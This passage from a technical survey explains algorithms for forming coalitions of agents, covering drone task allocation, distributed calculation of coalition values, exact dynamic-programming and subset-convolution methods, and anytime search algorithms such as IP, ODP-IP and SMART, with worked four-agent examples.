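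The method, TSAC-OCF, has a training stage and a planning stage. In training, a neural network learns by trial and error in simulation to choose tasks that keep costs low over the whole run, including the cost of later orders. The network is a transformer, which can take in a list of any length and compare each item with the others, so it can handle a changing number of open orders.

During planning, the drones take turns in a random order. Each one sees how much of every order the others have left uncovered, and the network assigns a probability to each task. Tasks that the drone could not reach in time or within its range get a probability of zero. The drone then draws a task according to these probabilities and proposes adding it to its schedule, or dropping it if it is already there. The drones accept the change only if it lowers the cost of the whole plan. They also keep a list of the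 plans they have already considered so that they do not revisit them.

This acceptance rule makes the process settle down. Zhou and colleagues define each drone's cost so that any change in it equals the change in the team's total, which makes the process an exact potential game. Every accepted move lowers the total, and there are finitely many plans, so the moves must end. The plan at that point is Nash-stable, meaning that no drone can lower the cost by changing only its own schedule, though two drones might still lower it by changing their schedules together. The proof gives no approximation factor, so a stable plan could in principle be much worse than the best one. The program also stops after a set number of rounds or consecutive rejected proposals, which may happen before the drones have tried every useful change.

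Zhou and colleagues compared TSAC-OCF with four other methods: a version of the Contract Net, a distributed genetic algorithm, and two methods that form overlapping coalitions without learning. One of the last two picks tasks at random, and the other uses fixed rules to match drones with tasks. They ran 1,000 randomly generated simulations at scales from 4 drones and 10 tasks to 32 drones and 80 tasks. All three methods with overlapping coalitions had lower costs than the Contract Net and the genetic algorithm. At the largest scale, TSAC-OCF's average cost was 39.76% lower than that of the fixed-rule method, which came second.

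In one run that Zhou and colleagues describe in detail, the cost was 82.09 instead of 124.22, a reduction of 33.92%. For orders of 30 or 60 kg, the fixed rules often assembled large groups of light drones, while the learned rule tended to use fewer, higher-capacity drones.

These percentages depend on how the cost is weighted. Undelivered load has a weight of 100, delay 10 and the expense of flying 1, so each unserved order adds at least 100. The two methods' costs differed by about 42 in that run, which is less than half the penalty for missing one of the 80 orders. Both methods delivered nearly all the goods, and a 34% lower cost does not mean that the drones flew 34% less or delivered 34% more.

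The method has also controlled four real miniature quadcopters, which flew in a space of 4 by 4 by 2 metres and changed course when new tasks appeared after 5 and 10 seconds. The flights show that the plans can be computed quickly enough and flown. Because a ground station did the planning and sent each drone its path by radio, they don't show that the drones could agree on a plan among themselves. The model also assumes reliable communication, and Zhou and colleagues leave unreliable communication for future work.

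### Dividing up the calculations

Before agents can compare coalitions, they have to calculate what each one is worth, and it makes sense to share this work. In the simplest arrangement, every agent calculates the value of every coalition it belongs to, so all ten members of a ten-agent coalition calculate the same value. With 20 agents, this takes 10,485,760 calculations to find 1,048,575 values.

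Shehory and Kraus's agents avoid some of the duplication by communicating. An agent contacts another with which it shares possible coalitions, commits to calculating the values of some of them, and removes from its own list those that other agents have committed to. Payne and Riley (2026), in *From Necklaces to Coalitions*, review the weaknesses that Talal Rahwan and Nicholas Jennings found in this scheme. It can take an enormous number of messages. Agents commit without knowing all of the others' commitments, so they still duplicate a great deal of work. Some agents also end up with far more to do than others.

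Rahwan and Jennings's own method, DCVC (Distributed Coalition Value Calculation), needs no messages. The agents agree in advance on how to list the coalitions of each size. With n agents, they split each list into n equal parts, and the first agent takes the first part, the second agent takes the second, and so on. Any leftover coalitions go to the agents in turn, with the rotation continuing from one list to the next. Each agent can work out its own share from its number and the total number of agents. Agents that cap coalition size at k can stop after the list for size k.

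The difficulty is that an agent's place in the list is unrelated to the coalitions it belongs to. Payne and Riley propose N-DCA, a method that gives each agent only coalitions it belongs to. Six agents can form 20 trios, which the two methods divide among the agents as follows (456 stands for the coalition {4,5,6}).

| Agent | DCVC | N-DCA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 456, 356, 346 | 123, 124, 125 |
| 2 | 345, 256, 246 | 234, 235, 236 |
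| 3 | 245, 236, 235 | 345, 346, 134 |
| 4 | 234, 156, 146, 124 | 456, 145, 245, 246 |
| 5 | 145, 136, 135, 123 | 156, 256, 356, 135 |
| 6 | 134, 126, 125 | 126, 136, 146 |

DCVC assigns half of the three-agent coalitions to agents that don't belong to them, and agent 1 is not a member of any of the three whose values it has to calculate.

N-DCA places the agents in a circle and represents a coalition as a necklace, with white beads for members and black beads for everyone else. Rotating the necklace gives another coalition with the same spacing. With six agents, the pattern "myself and the next two agents" gives 123 for agent 1 and 234 for agent 2. Two other patterns are "myself, the next agent, and the agent three places after me" and the same with four places instead of three. Together, the three patterns give each agent three trios, 18 in all, and each agent belongs to the trios whose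 values it has to calculate.

The last pattern takes every second agent. It produces only two trios, because agents 1, 3 and 5 all produce 135, and agents 2, 4 and 6 all produce 246. For such repeating patterns, a fixed rule decides which agents do the work and rotates the duty so that the same agents don't always get the extra coalitions. In the table, the extra coalitions go to agents 4 and 5. The designer can choose a rotation that keeps the agents' total numbers of coalitions within one of each other, or one that keeps their numbers within one for each coalition size. When the number of agents is prime, either rotation balances both the totals and the numbers for each size.

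The necklaces take longer to generate than DCVC's lists. On a laptop, Payne and Riley generated all the coalitions of 25 agents in 1.70 seconds with N-DCA and 0.29 seconds with DCVC. The difference matters only if the values are very quick to calculate. Even at 10 microseconds per value, an agent needs over 13 seconds to value its share of 1.34 million coalitions, but less than a tenth of a second to generate that share with either method.

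DCVC's assignments do no harm when agents are cooperative. But a self-interested agent has no reason to spend effort valuing a coalition it can never join, and it may have a reason to report a false value. In the four-agent example with a cap of two, {1,4} and {3,4} tie at 80. Suppose agent 3 is assigned to value {1,4}. If it reports 79, {3,4} wins the tie and agent 3 gets a share of 80, when it might otherwise have joined agent 2 for a share of 55. Total welfare falls from 135 to 130, and nobody notices the false report because DCVC eliminates the duplicate calculations that would have exposed it.

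N-DCA would not have agent 3 calculate the value of {1,4}, but it might have agent 4 calculate the value of {3,4}. If agent 4 would rather work with agent 1, it can understate that value. Payne and Riley acknowledge that agents can still misreport the values of coalitions they belong to. Preventing this would require rewards that make honest reporting each agent's best choice, and nobody has yet designed such a system for dividing up these calculations.

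## Finding the best division of the agents exactly

The greedy rules reached a welfare of at most 145 on the four-agent table, although the best division is worth 150. Once the agents know the value of every coalition, a computer can find the best division with certainty without checking every coalition structure. The usual method is dynamic programming, which solves small groups first and reuses the answers for larger ones. Each extra agent roughly triples the work. Until October 2026, nobody had a method whose work grew more slowly for arbitrary coalition values, and the improvement since then is tiny.

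### The problem and why it is hard

Given a set A of n agents and a characteristic function v, the problem is to find a coalition structure {C₁, …, Cₖ} of A that maximizes v(C₁) + … + v(Cₖ).

Finding the best division exactly is NP-hard because, as the first section explained, a fast method would also solve set packing. Suppose there are six agents and four sets, {1,2,3}, {3,4}, {4,5,6} and {1,6}, each worth 1, while every other coalition is worth 0. The highest welfare is 2, for example from {1,2,3} and {4,5,6}, so at most two of the four sets can be chosen without overlap.

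Rahwan and colleagues state the hardness result for programs that can look up any coalition's value but aren't given the full table of values. In the example, a lookup only checks whether a coalition is in the collection, so a problem with 60 agents might be described on one page, while the full table would have more than 10¹⁸ entries. "Fast" means fast relative to the length of that description, rather than the size of the table.

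A program that knows nothing about the values in advance would have to look up all 2ⁿ − 1 of them to guarantee the best division, even if P equalled NP. *Coalition structure generation with worst case guarantees* (Sandholm, Larson and colleagues, 1999) points out that ignoring even one coalition can make the result arbitrarily bad, because that coalition may be worth far more than all the others.

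### Working up from small groups

Yeh's dynamic programming algorithm, DP, dates from 1986, seven years before the workshop where research on coalition formation among software agents began. Let f(C) be the highest welfare that the members of C can achieve by dividing themselves in any way, or by staying together. A single agent has no choice, so f(C) = v(C). For a larger coalition,

f(C) = max { v(C), max [ f(C′) + f(C″) ] },

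where the inner maximum covers every way of splitting C into two parts, C′ and C″.

Two-way splits are enough even if the best division has many coalitions, because f(C′) and f(C″) already allow for further splitting. Suppose the best division of C has five coalitions, with the members of two in C′ and the members of the other three in C″. The two coalitions must be the best division of C′, because otherwise a better one could replace them and raise the total without changing the other three. Likewise, the three must be the best division of C″. The best total is therefore f(C′) + f(C″) for this split, and DP finds it by trying every two-way split.

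On the four-agent table, DP starts with the single agents, worth 30, 40, 25 and 45, and then works through the pairs, the trios and the full group.

| Coalition | Value together | Best split | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2} | 50 | 30 + 40 = 70 | 70 |
| {1,3} | 60 | 30 + 25 = 55 | 60 |
| {1,4} | 80 | 30 + 45 = 75 | 80 |
| {2,3} | 55 | 40 + 25 = 65 | 65 |
| {2,4} | 70 | 40 + 45 = 85 | 85 |
| {3,4} | 80 | 25 + 45 = 70 | 80 |
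| {1,2,3} | 90 | {2} and {1,3}: 40 + 60 = 100 | 100 |
| {1,2,4} | 120 | {2} and {1,4}: 40 + 80 = 120 | 120 |
| {1,3,4} | 100 | {1} and {3,4}: 30 + 80 = 110 | 110 |
| {2,3,4} | 115 | {2} and {3,4}: 40 + 80 = 120 | 120 |
| {1,2,3,4} | 140 | {1,2} and {3,4}: 70 + 80 = 150 | 150 |

The last row gives the maximum welfare, 150. To recover the division that achieves it, DP also records the best option for each coalition and traces these choices back from the last row. The full group splits into {1,2} and {3,4}. Agents 1 and 2 are worth more apart, so {1,2} splits again, while {3,4} stays together, giving {1}, {2}, {3,4}. Two other splits of the full group, {1} with {2,3,4} and {2} with {1,3,4}, also reach 150 and lead to the same division.

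If each option that DP considers for a coalition counts as one step, a coalition of s members takes 2^(s−1) steps, including one for staying together. The four singles take one step each, the six pairs two, the four trios four and the full group eight, for a total of 4 + 12 + 16 + 8 = 40 steps.

A quicker way to get this total for any n is to count the ways to place each agent in the first part, in the second part or outside the coalition. There are 3ⁿ such arrangements. (If one part is empty, the coalition stays together.) The arrangement with everyone outside doesn't count. The rest come in pairs that differ only in which part is first, and each pair is one step, so there are (3ⁿ − 1)/2 steps.

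| Agents | Steps of DP | Coalition structures |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 | 15 |
| 10 | 29,524 | 115,975 |
| 30 | about 1.03 × 10¹⁴ | about 8.5 × 10²³ |

With four agents, listing all the coalition structures takes less work than DP. DP needs fewer steps from eight agents on, and the gap grows quickly. At a billion steps per second, DP takes about 29 hours for 30 agents, while checking every structure would take 27 million years. For 40 agents, however, DP would take about 190 years. If DP is stopped early, even after 28 of the 29 hours, it returns no coalition structure, because it reaches the full group only at the very end.

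### Which splits the computer can skip

Much of this work is redundant, and Sandholm and colleagues' coalition structure graph helps show why. Each point in the graph is a coalition structure, and a line connects two structures if splitting one coalition in two turns the first into the second. The grand coalition is at the bottom, and the structures at each level up have one more coalition. With four agents, the levels have 1, 7, 6 and 1 structures. When DP traces back its choices, it moves up from the grand coalition one split at a time until no further split helps.

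Several sequences of splits usually lead to the same division of the agents. For example, one can reach {1}, {2}, {3,4} through {1,2} and {3,4}, through {1} and {2,3,4}, or through {2} and {1,3,4}. DP evaluates the splits on all three routes, but one route is enough.

A later version, ODP (for "optimal DP"), keeps just enough splits to reach every structure. It orders groups by their lowest-numbered member, so {1,4} comes before {2,3}. It considers every split of the grand coalition, but considers a split of a smaller coalition only if both parts come before the group of all agents outside that coalition. With four agents, for example, it considers splitting {1,2} into {1} and {2} because both come before {3,4}, but it never considers splitting {3,4} because {1,2} comes before both {3} and {4}.

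Every structure still has a route up from the grand coalition that uses only permitted splits. To find one for a structure with at least three coalitions, we put the coalitions in order and merge the first two. All the other agents come later in the order, so ODP considers the split that undoes this merger. We repeat this until only two coalitions remain, then merge those. Reversing the mergers gives the route.

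Splitting any coalition smaller than the grand coalition divides all the agents into three groups, which are the coalition's two parts and the agents outside it. The same three groups can come from three different splits, depending on which group is outside. ODP keeps only one of the three, which is why it saves about two thirds of the work. It can't skip any splits of the grand coalition, because these leave no agents outside, but they make up a small share of the total when there are many agents. With four agents, ODP keeps 13 of the 25 splits, and with ten it keeps 9,841 of 28,501.

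Some of the values that ODP stores are too low. For example, it records 100 for {1,3,4} because it never evaluates the split worth 110. This makes the route through {2} and {1,3,4} appear to be worth only 140. But ODP still evaluates the route through {1,2} and {3,4}, so it finds 150. Rahwan and colleagues report a proof that no smaller set of splits can guarantee the best division for every table. ODP takes about 0.01 seconds for 15 agents. It is three times as fast as DP, but its work still triples with each additional agent, so it can handle only about one more agent than DP in the same time.

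One can also choose which sizes of coalition to split, as Taguelmimt, Aknine and colleagues (2026) do in *Subspace-Focused Search Method for Optimal Coalition Structure Generation*. With four agents, it is enough to split the pairs and the full group, leaving the trios whole. This also takes 13 splits. For larger numbers of agents, a preliminary program estimates how long splitting each size would take and looks for the fastest combination of sizes that leaves a route to each type of structure. It needs to run only once for a given number of agents, because the routes don't depend on the coalition values. The search then combines dynamic programming with ways of ruling out unpromising structures, as do the other fast exact methods in "Searching for a good division under a time limit".

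### Counting instead of comparing

*Set partitioning via inclusion-exclusion* (Björklund, Husfeldt and Koivisto, 2009) gives a method that is, in theory, much faster than ODP. It solves several partition problems in time 2ⁿ multiplied by a polynomial in n. The method counts divisions using simple totals for each subset of the agents, instead of going through the splits of each coalition.

Suppose three agents may form only the coalitions {1}, {3}, {1,2} and {2,3}. There are two ways to divide them into two of these coalitions: {1} with {2,3}, and {1,2} with {3}. The method first counts the ways to choose two permitted coalitions in order, with repeats allowed, which gives 4² = 16. It then subtracts the choices that leave someone out, which use only agents 1 and 2, only 1 and 3, or only 2 and 3. Each of these pairs of agents contains two permitted coalitions, so this removes 3 × 2² = 12. But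 the one choice that uses only agent 1 has been subtracted twice, as has the one that uses only agent 3, so the method adds 1 back for each. This leaves 16 − 12 + 2 = 6 ordered choices that include all three agents.

These six are three pairs of coalitions, each in two possible orders. Two of the pairs are the correct divisions. The third is {1,2} with {2,3}, which includes everyone but uses agent 2 twice. The method excludes this pair by also counting the total number of members, which is four here but must be three in a division of three agents.

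To find the best division rather than just count divisions, the method assigns each coalition a variable x raised to the coalition's value. Multiplying powers of x adds their exponents, so the division into {1}, {2} and {3,4} contributes x³⁰ × x⁴⁰ × x⁸⁰ = x¹⁵⁰. After the adding and subtracting, the highest remaining exponent is the maximum welfare.

The size of the values matters because the program keeps a separate count for every possible total. If all values are whole numbers and M is the largest, the running time is about 2ⁿ × M. Writing the same values in cents instead of dollars makes M a hundred times as large, although the problem hasn't changed. For 30 agents, 3ⁿ is about 190,000 times 2ⁿ, so the method loses its advantage over DP once M is much above 190,000, even if one ignores the polynomial factors.

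In practice the method does far worse than this. A program can pack all the counts into one huge integer, for example by setting x to 1,000, but then x¹⁵⁰ alone has 451 digits. Rahwan and colleagues explain that the theoretical analysis leaves out the time needed to multiply such numbers. In tests by Michalak and colleagues, the running time grew roughly like 6ⁿ, according to *ODSS* (Changder, Aknine and colleagues, 2020). Fifteen agents would take several months. For small integer values and a very large number of agents, the 2ⁿ bound must eventually give the method the advantage, but no computer could store the coalition values for a problem of that size.

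### Getting below 3ⁿ

The remaining question is whether an exact method can take much less than 3ⁿ time however large the values are. The answer depends on how fast max-sum subset convolution can be computed. This operation takes two tables, f and g, each giving a number for every subset of the agents. For each subset S, it finds the highest f(A) + g(B) over all ways to split S into A and B, either of which may be empty.

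If both tables contain the coalition values, with 0 for the empty set, the operation finds the best division of every group into at most two coalitions. Applying it again to two copies of the result doubles the limit to four, and each further round doubles it again, so five rounds are enough for 30 agents. A faster convolution would therefore speed up coalition structure generation by almost the same factor. Most research is on the min-sum version, which finds the lowest sum, but changing the sign of every value turns one version into the other.

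In 2024, trying all the splits was still the fastest known exact method for arbitrary values (Stoian, *Approximate Min-Sum Subset Convolution*). Stoian conjectured that no algorithm could reduce the base from 3 to any smaller constant without becoming much slower for large values. The paper also gives a faster approximate algorithm that gets within a factor of 1 + ε of the lowest sum in about 2ⁿ × log M/ε time, so doubling the values barely increases the running time. A corresponding method approximates the highest sum. With an error of at most 1% in each of five rounds, 30 agents would get at least 95% of the maximum welfare.

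In October 2026 Stoian disproved the conjecture, using a result from earlier that month on the min-plus matrix product. Suppose one table lists the cost of travelling from each of D homes to each of D stations, and another lists the cost from each station to each of D offices. The min-plus product gives the cost of the cheapest trip from each home to each office. Trying every station for every trip takes D³ steps, and for decades nobody could lower the exponent. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowered it to 2.9995 for whole numbers of moderate size. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, discovered the algorithm and verified the paper's main results in the proof-checking language Lean.

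*Truly Sub-3^n Min-Sum Subset Convolution and Join Ordering* (Stoian, 2026) turns subset convolution into a series of these products. Each agent can again be in the first part, in the second part or outside both. Stoian labels every agent X, Y or Z. An agent labelled X can't be outside, one labelled Y can't be in the first part, and one labelled Z can't be in the second. One matrix product then compares all the splits that the labels permit.

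For example, give agents 1 and 2 the label X, agent 4 the label Y and agent 3 the label Z. One entry of the product has agent 3 in the first part and agent 4 outside, so only agents 1 and 2 still need a place. If both tables contain the coalition values from the four-agent example, and the aim is the highest sum, this entry compares four options:

- {3} and {1,2}: 25 + 50 = 75
- {1,3} and {2}: 60 + 40 = 100
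- {2,3} and {1}: 55 + 30 = 85
- {1,2,3} together: 90

The highest is 100, as DP found for {1,2,3}. These labels never allow agents 3 and 4 in the same part, so other sets of labels have to cover the split into {1,2} and {3,4}.

Each set of labels permits two of the three positions for every agent, so covering every split takes roughly 1.5ⁿ sets. With the labels evenly distributed, each matrix has 2^(n/3) rows and columns, and ordinary matrix multiplication takes 2ⁿ steps. The total is 1.5ⁿ × 2ⁿ = 3ⁿ, which is no improvement. But Stoian proves that if a D × D product takes only D^(3−δ) steps, the convolution takes about (2 + 2^(−δ))ⁿ. This gives a running time of 2.9997ⁿ, or 2.9987ⁿ on average for a randomized version that always returns the exact answer. Larger values multiply the running time only by a polynomial in their number of digits. Stoian used OpenAI's ChatGPT-6 Astra to develop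 the algorithm.

The paper applies the result to choosing the order in which a database program combines tables, but the same convolution solves coalition structure generation. Faster algorithms for the matrix product followed within weeks. *Simple, Faster (min, +) Matrix Multiplication and APSP* (Saha and Ye, 2026) reduced the exponent to 2.9964 with a simpler algorithm, and *Faster Deterministic All-Pairs Shortest Paths with Real Edge Weights* (Essayag and Zabokritskiy, 2026) reached 2.99297 in November. With that exponent, Stoian's formula gives a base of about 2.9952.

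These improvements don't help with dividing 30 agents. Replacing 3³⁰ with 2.9952³⁰ saves about 5%, while Stoian's bound includes an extra factor of over 400 million at that size. The extra factor grows more slowly than the saving, so the new method eventually becomes faster. But even without that factor, the work would be halved only with more than 400 agents, and a table of their coalition values would have over 10¹²⁰ entries. Essayag and Zabokritskiy likewise note that their algorithm uses its fast routine only for extremely large inputs.

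Nobody yet knows whether an exact method can take far fewer than 3ⁿ steps for arbitrary values. Faster matrix multiplication could lower Stoian's base further, but not below 2.5, because writing out the entries of a D × D product takes at least D² steps. Even 2.5ⁿ would cut the work for 30 agents by a factor of about 240 compared with 3ⁿ, if the extra factor in the running time were small. The only known lower bound is the roughly 2ⁿ steps needed to read the values, and whether an algorithm can come close to that is also unknown.

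## Searching for a good division under a time limit

Dynamic programming returns nothing until it finishes, so agents with a deadline need an anytime algorithm. They also need to know how far its current answer could be from the best one.

### How much searching a guarantee takes

Suppose a program examines some of the coalition structures and returns the most valuable one. It can guarantee a result within some factor of the maximum welfare only if every coalition appears in at least one structure it examines. Sandholm and colleagues prove that the smallest search that meets this condition examines every structure with one or two coalitions. For n agents, there are 2^(n−1) of these, and the best of them is within a factor of n of the maximum welfare, as long as no coalition has a negative value.

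The guarantee is easy to prove. Every coalition C appears in a structure with at most two coalitions: C and the coalition of all the other agents, or C alone if it is the grand coalition. The best structure found is therefore worth at least as much as the most valuable coalition. The optimal structure contains at most n coalitions, each worth no more than the most valuable one, so it is worth at most n times as much as the best structure found.

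A smaller search fails because it misses at least one coalition that includes agent 1. There are 2^(n−1) such coalitions, since each of the other n − 1 agents is either in or out. Each structure contains only one of them, because agent 1 can't be in two coalitions at once, so the program must search at least 2^(n−1) structures to cover them all.

No other set of 2^(n−1) structures works either. The same count applies to every agent, so with exactly 2^(n−1) structures, each of the 2ⁿ − 1 coalitions must appear exactly once. The grand coalition is a structure by itself, which leaves 2ⁿ − 2 coalitions for the other 2^(n−1) − 1 structures, an average of two each. Each of these structures has at least two coalitions, so they all have exactly two.

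For the four-agent table, the search covers eight structures.

| Structure | Welfare | Structure | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2,3,4} | 140 | {4}, {1,2,3} | 135 |
| {1}, {2,3,4} | 145 | {1,2}, {3,4} | 130 |
| {2}, {1,3,4} | 140 | {1,3}, {2,4} | 130 |
| {3}, {1,2,4} | 145 | {1,4}, {2,3} | 135 |

The best structure the search finds is worth 145, only 5 less than the maximum, although the search is guaranteed to reach just a quarter of that. For other tables of values, the result can be as low as the guarantee allows. If each agent is worth 1 alone and every larger group is worth 0, the search finds a structure worth 1, while the best possible structure is worth n.

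Examining one more structure, the one in which every agent works alone, cuts the factor to n/2, rounded up. Let B be the value of the best structure found so far. The agents who work alone in the optimal structure are together worth at most B, because they all appear in the structure just examined. Each of the other coalitions has at least two members and is also worth at most B. The maximum welfare is therefore at most B times the number of larger coalitions, plus one more B if anyone works alone. With n agents, this is at most B times n/2, with n/2 rounded up.

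After that, progress is slower. Sandholm and colleagues next search structures with n − 1 coalitions, then n − 2, and so on. Their formula gives the following guarantees for ten agents.

| Structures examined | Guaranteed factor |
|---|---|
| fewer than 512 | none |
| 512 | 10 |
| 513 | 5 |
| 1,308 | 3 |
| 30,015 | 2 |
| 115,975 (all) | 1 |

The order of the search strongly affects how many structures must be examined to guarantee a value within a factor of 2 of the best. Nine agents can form 21,147 structures, and Sandholm and colleagues' order requires examining about 10,000 of them. Rahwan and colleagues report that a later order by Dang and Jennings requires about 21,000, nearly the full set, and that one of their own requires about 2,000.

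None of the three orders depends on the coalition values, so their guarantees hold for any table of values. A program that uses the values can usually give a much better guarantee for the specific table it is given.

### Searching by group size

The algorithm IP (for "integer partition") groups coalition structures by the sizes of their coalitions. Four agents can divide in five ways by size: 4, 1+3, 2+2, 1+1+2 and 1+1+1+1. Thirty agents can divide in only 5,604. For each combination of sizes, IP calculates a lower and an upper bound on the value of the best structure before it examines any structure with those sizes.

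The upper bound for a type of structure is the sum of the highest values for the coalition sizes it contains. In the four-agent example, the highest values are 45 for one agent, 80 for a pair, 120 for a trio and 140 for the full group, so no structure of type 1+3 can be worth more than 45 + 120 = 165. The lower bound uses average values. Every coalition of a given size appears in the same number of structures of a given type, so the average welfare of all 1+3 structures is the average value of a single agent (35) plus that of a trio (106.25), or 141.25. The best 1+3 structure must be worth at least this average.

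| Sizes | Number of structures | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 140 | 140 |
| 1+3 | 4 | 141.25 | 165 |
| 2+2 | 3 | 131.67 | 160 |
| 1+1+2 | 6 | 135.83 | 170 |
| 1+1+1+1 | 1 | 140 | 180 |

The highest lower bound is 141.25, so IP discards the grand coalition. It then searches the remaining types, starting with the one that has the highest upper bound. The only structure of type 1+1+1+1 is worth 140, below the type's upper bound of 180, because the bound counts agent 4's value of 45 four times. IP next searches type 1+1+2 and finds {1}, {2}, {3,4}, worth 150.

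Types 1+3 and 2+2 could still contain something better, since their upper bounds are 165 and 160. IP searches them with branch-and-bound, which builds each solution piece by piece and abandons it once its upper bound is too low to beat the best solution found so far. If the first pair is {1,2}, worth 50, the other pair can add at most 80. That makes 130, which can't beat 150, so IP skips the other pair. The pair {1,3} also fails, with 60 + 80 = 140. For {1,4} the limit is 160, so IP has to check its partner {2,3}, and the total is only 135. A similar check of type 1+3 then proves that 150 is the maximum.

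If IP had stopped before checking those last two types, it would already have had an upper bound of 165 on the value of any structure. Its answer of 150 was therefore guaranteed to be within a factor of 1.1 of the maximum, a much better guarantee than Sandholm and colleagues' order can give for an unknown table.

IP's speed depends on how soon it finds a good structure and on how close the bounds are to the true values. In the worst case it constructs every structure, which takes up to nⁿ steps. But Rahwan and colleagues report that it solves problems with 30 agents in seconds for some random tables.

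### Running two searches side by side

IDP, an improved version of dynamic programming, has the opposite strengths. It takes the same time for every table with n agents, and that time grows like 3ⁿ. It splits a coalition smaller than the full group only if neither part has more members than there are agents outside the coalition. It therefore never splits a smaller coalition containing more than two thirds of the agents, because the larger part would have more than a third of all the agents and fewer than a third are outside it.

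An early combination ran IDP on coalitions up to a chosen size and then switched to IP. Rahwan, Michalak and Jennings (2012), in *A Hybrid Algorithm for Coalition Structure Generation*, found that switching at the wrong size could make the program slower by orders of magnitude, even though IP then had more information. This happens because IDP replaces a coalition's own value with the value of its best division. The highest value for many sizes goes up, which raises the upper bounds, so IP can abandon fewer branches.

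Their solution was to run IDP and IP at the same time. As IDP finishes the small coalitions, it identifies those that would be worth more if split up, and IP can skip every structure that contains one. In the four-agent example, agents 1 and 2 are worth 50 together and 70 apart, so IP can skip every structure that contains {1,2}. The same applies to {2,3} and {2,4}. IP can also skip a branch when several coalitions it has already chosen are together worth less than the best division of all their members. With 19 agents, IDP finds the best division of every group of up to nine agents in less than a second, so IP can use these results early in its search.

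IP starts with the structures that IDP would reach last. Once IP has dealt with those, IDP can stop at a smaller coalition size. Neither program has to wait for the other, and nobody has to choose when to switch between them.

Rahwan and colleagues tested this combination on six kinds of random tables with 15 to 25 agents. It was faster than the earlier combination on four of them, even when the earlier one switched at the ideal size, and nearly as fast on the other two. They extrapolated all running times above 24 hours, so some of the largest differences are estimates.

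ODP-IP, a later version, became the standard exact method. In their 2015 survey, Rahwan and colleagues report that it divides 30 agents in seconds for various random tables, but they think it is unlikely to handle 40 or more.

### Giving up some welfare for speed

ODP-IP has no useful limit on its running time below that of dynamic programming. Service and Adams's method guarantees both a time limit and an approximation factor. It divides a small group of agents optimally and adds the most valuable coalition that the others can form.

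The program first finds the most valuable coalition within each group. It then runs IDP, starting with the smallest groups. For each group C, it adds the welfare from the best division of C to the value of the best single coalition among the agents outside C, and it keeps the highest total. Once it has processed every group of up to n/r agents, the highest total is at least 1/r of the maximum welfare.

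The proof starts by sorting the coalitions of the optimal structure into r bundles whose values are as equal as possible. Let T be the most valuable coalition in the richest bundle. Every other bundle must be worth at least as much as the richest bundle without T, because otherwise moving T into that bundle would make the values more equal. So T plus any other bundle is worth at least as much as the richest bundle, which has at least 1/r of the total value.

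At least one bundle has at most n/r agents. This bundle is valuable enough by itself if it is the richest, and together with T otherwise. In both cases, the program has considered a group and a coalition worth at least as much.

With r = 2 on the four-agent table, the program covers groups of one or two agents. Agents 1 and 2 do best working separately, for a total value of 70, and the best coalition among the others is {3,4}, with a value of 80. The total of 150 is the maximum, although the guarantee is only for half of that.

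Rahwan and colleagues give the running times, which grow roughly as follows.

| Guaranteed factor | Growth in running time |
|---|---|
| 2 | √n × 2.83ⁿ |
| 3 | √n × 2.38ⁿ |
| 4 | √n × 2.09ⁿ |
| 5 or more | n × 2ⁿ |

For 30 agents, √n × 2.83ⁿ is almost the same as 3ⁿ, so settling for half the maximum welfare would save hardly any time. Settling for a third reduces the estimate by a factor of about 180. These formulas leave out constant factors, so they are only a rough guide to actual times.

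In *Randomized Coalition Structure Generation* (2011), Service and Adams use random choices to speed up the search. Their algorithm finds a division whose value is within a factor of 1.5 of the best in about √n × 2.587ⁿ time, or within a factor of 4 in about 2ⁿ time. These guarantees hold only with high probability.

### Faster programs and fair comparisons

Since 2019, most new exact methods have combined IDP and IP. ODSS, by Changder and colleagues, is designed to keep the two from searching the same structures. Ten agents allow 42 combinations of coalition sizes, and ODSS initially assigns five, such as 3+3+4 and 2+4+4, to IP and the rest to IDP. BOSS, a 2021 method from the same group, also combines IDP and IP and always finds the best division.

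Changder, Aknine and Dutta describe another method from this group, ImDP, in *An Imperfect Algorithm for Coalition Structure Generation* (2019). It takes about n × 2ⁿ steps instead of 3ⁿ, but it misses the best division for some tables. On one kind of table with 27 agents, it took 91% less time than ODP-IP.

*Faster Optimal Coalition Structure Generation via Offline Coalition Selection and Graph-Based Search* (Taguelmimt, Aknine and colleagues, 2024) presents SMART, an algorithm that runs many searches in parallel and is guaranteed to find the best division. Its dynamic programming part, CDP, divides the work between two processes. With ten agents, one process splits groups of 2, 4, 6 and 10 agents, which covers 39 of the 42 combinations of group sizes. It misses 2+3+5, for example, because reaching that combination always requires splitting a group of 5, 7 or 8. The other process splits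 groups of 2, 8 and 10 and covers the three missing combinations. Further processes search selected parts of the space for the best division, and others run a version of IP.

Taguelmimt and colleagues tested SMART on tables with 20 to 27 agents, and it was always the fastest. For 24 agents and normally distributed values, it took about 92% less time than BOSS and 91% less than ODP-IP. Part of this advantage comes from using more processes, so Taguelmimt and colleagues also built a parallel version of ODP-IP with as many processes as SMART. SMART took 54% less time than this version, which is a fairer measure of the new ideas.

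SEFAR, the method of Taguelmimt and colleagues that chooses which coalition sizes to split, also runs several processes and guarantees the best division. It was a conference paper in 2022, two years before SMART, so its tests do not include SMART. The two methods can still be roughly compared, because both papers give worst-case times for IDP and ODP on the same model of processor, and these times are identical for 22 agents.

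| Method | Seconds for 22 agents | Seconds for 27 agents |
|---|---|---|
| IDP | 24.7 | 7,078 |
| ODP | 19.8 | 5,508 |
| IDP on two processes | 15.7 | 5,196 |
| CDP, the dynamic programming part of SMART | 12.3 | 3,390 |
| SEFAR, without discarding by upper bounds | 7.9 | not tested |

SEFAR is about three times as fast as IDP for 22 agents, but it uses multiple processes, and their number varies with the number of agents (three for eight agents). Its tests include no parallel version of IDP or ODP-IP, so they don't show how much of the gain comes from extra hardware. In the full comparison with ODP-IP and BOSS, on nine kinds of tables with 15 to 22 agents, SEFAR was faster on some kinds, about equal on others, and slower than ODP-IP on one.

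Like SEFAR, SMART needs a preliminary program to choose which coalition sizes to split. The program only has to run once for each number of agents, so a dispatcher who divides the same 25 vehicles every morning can reuse the result. But Taguelmimt and colleagues calculate that the worst-case time for this preparation grows faster than 4ⁿ, while the search time grows like 3ⁿ. For a single problem of a new size, the preparation could take longer than the search.

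### Hundreds or thousands of agents

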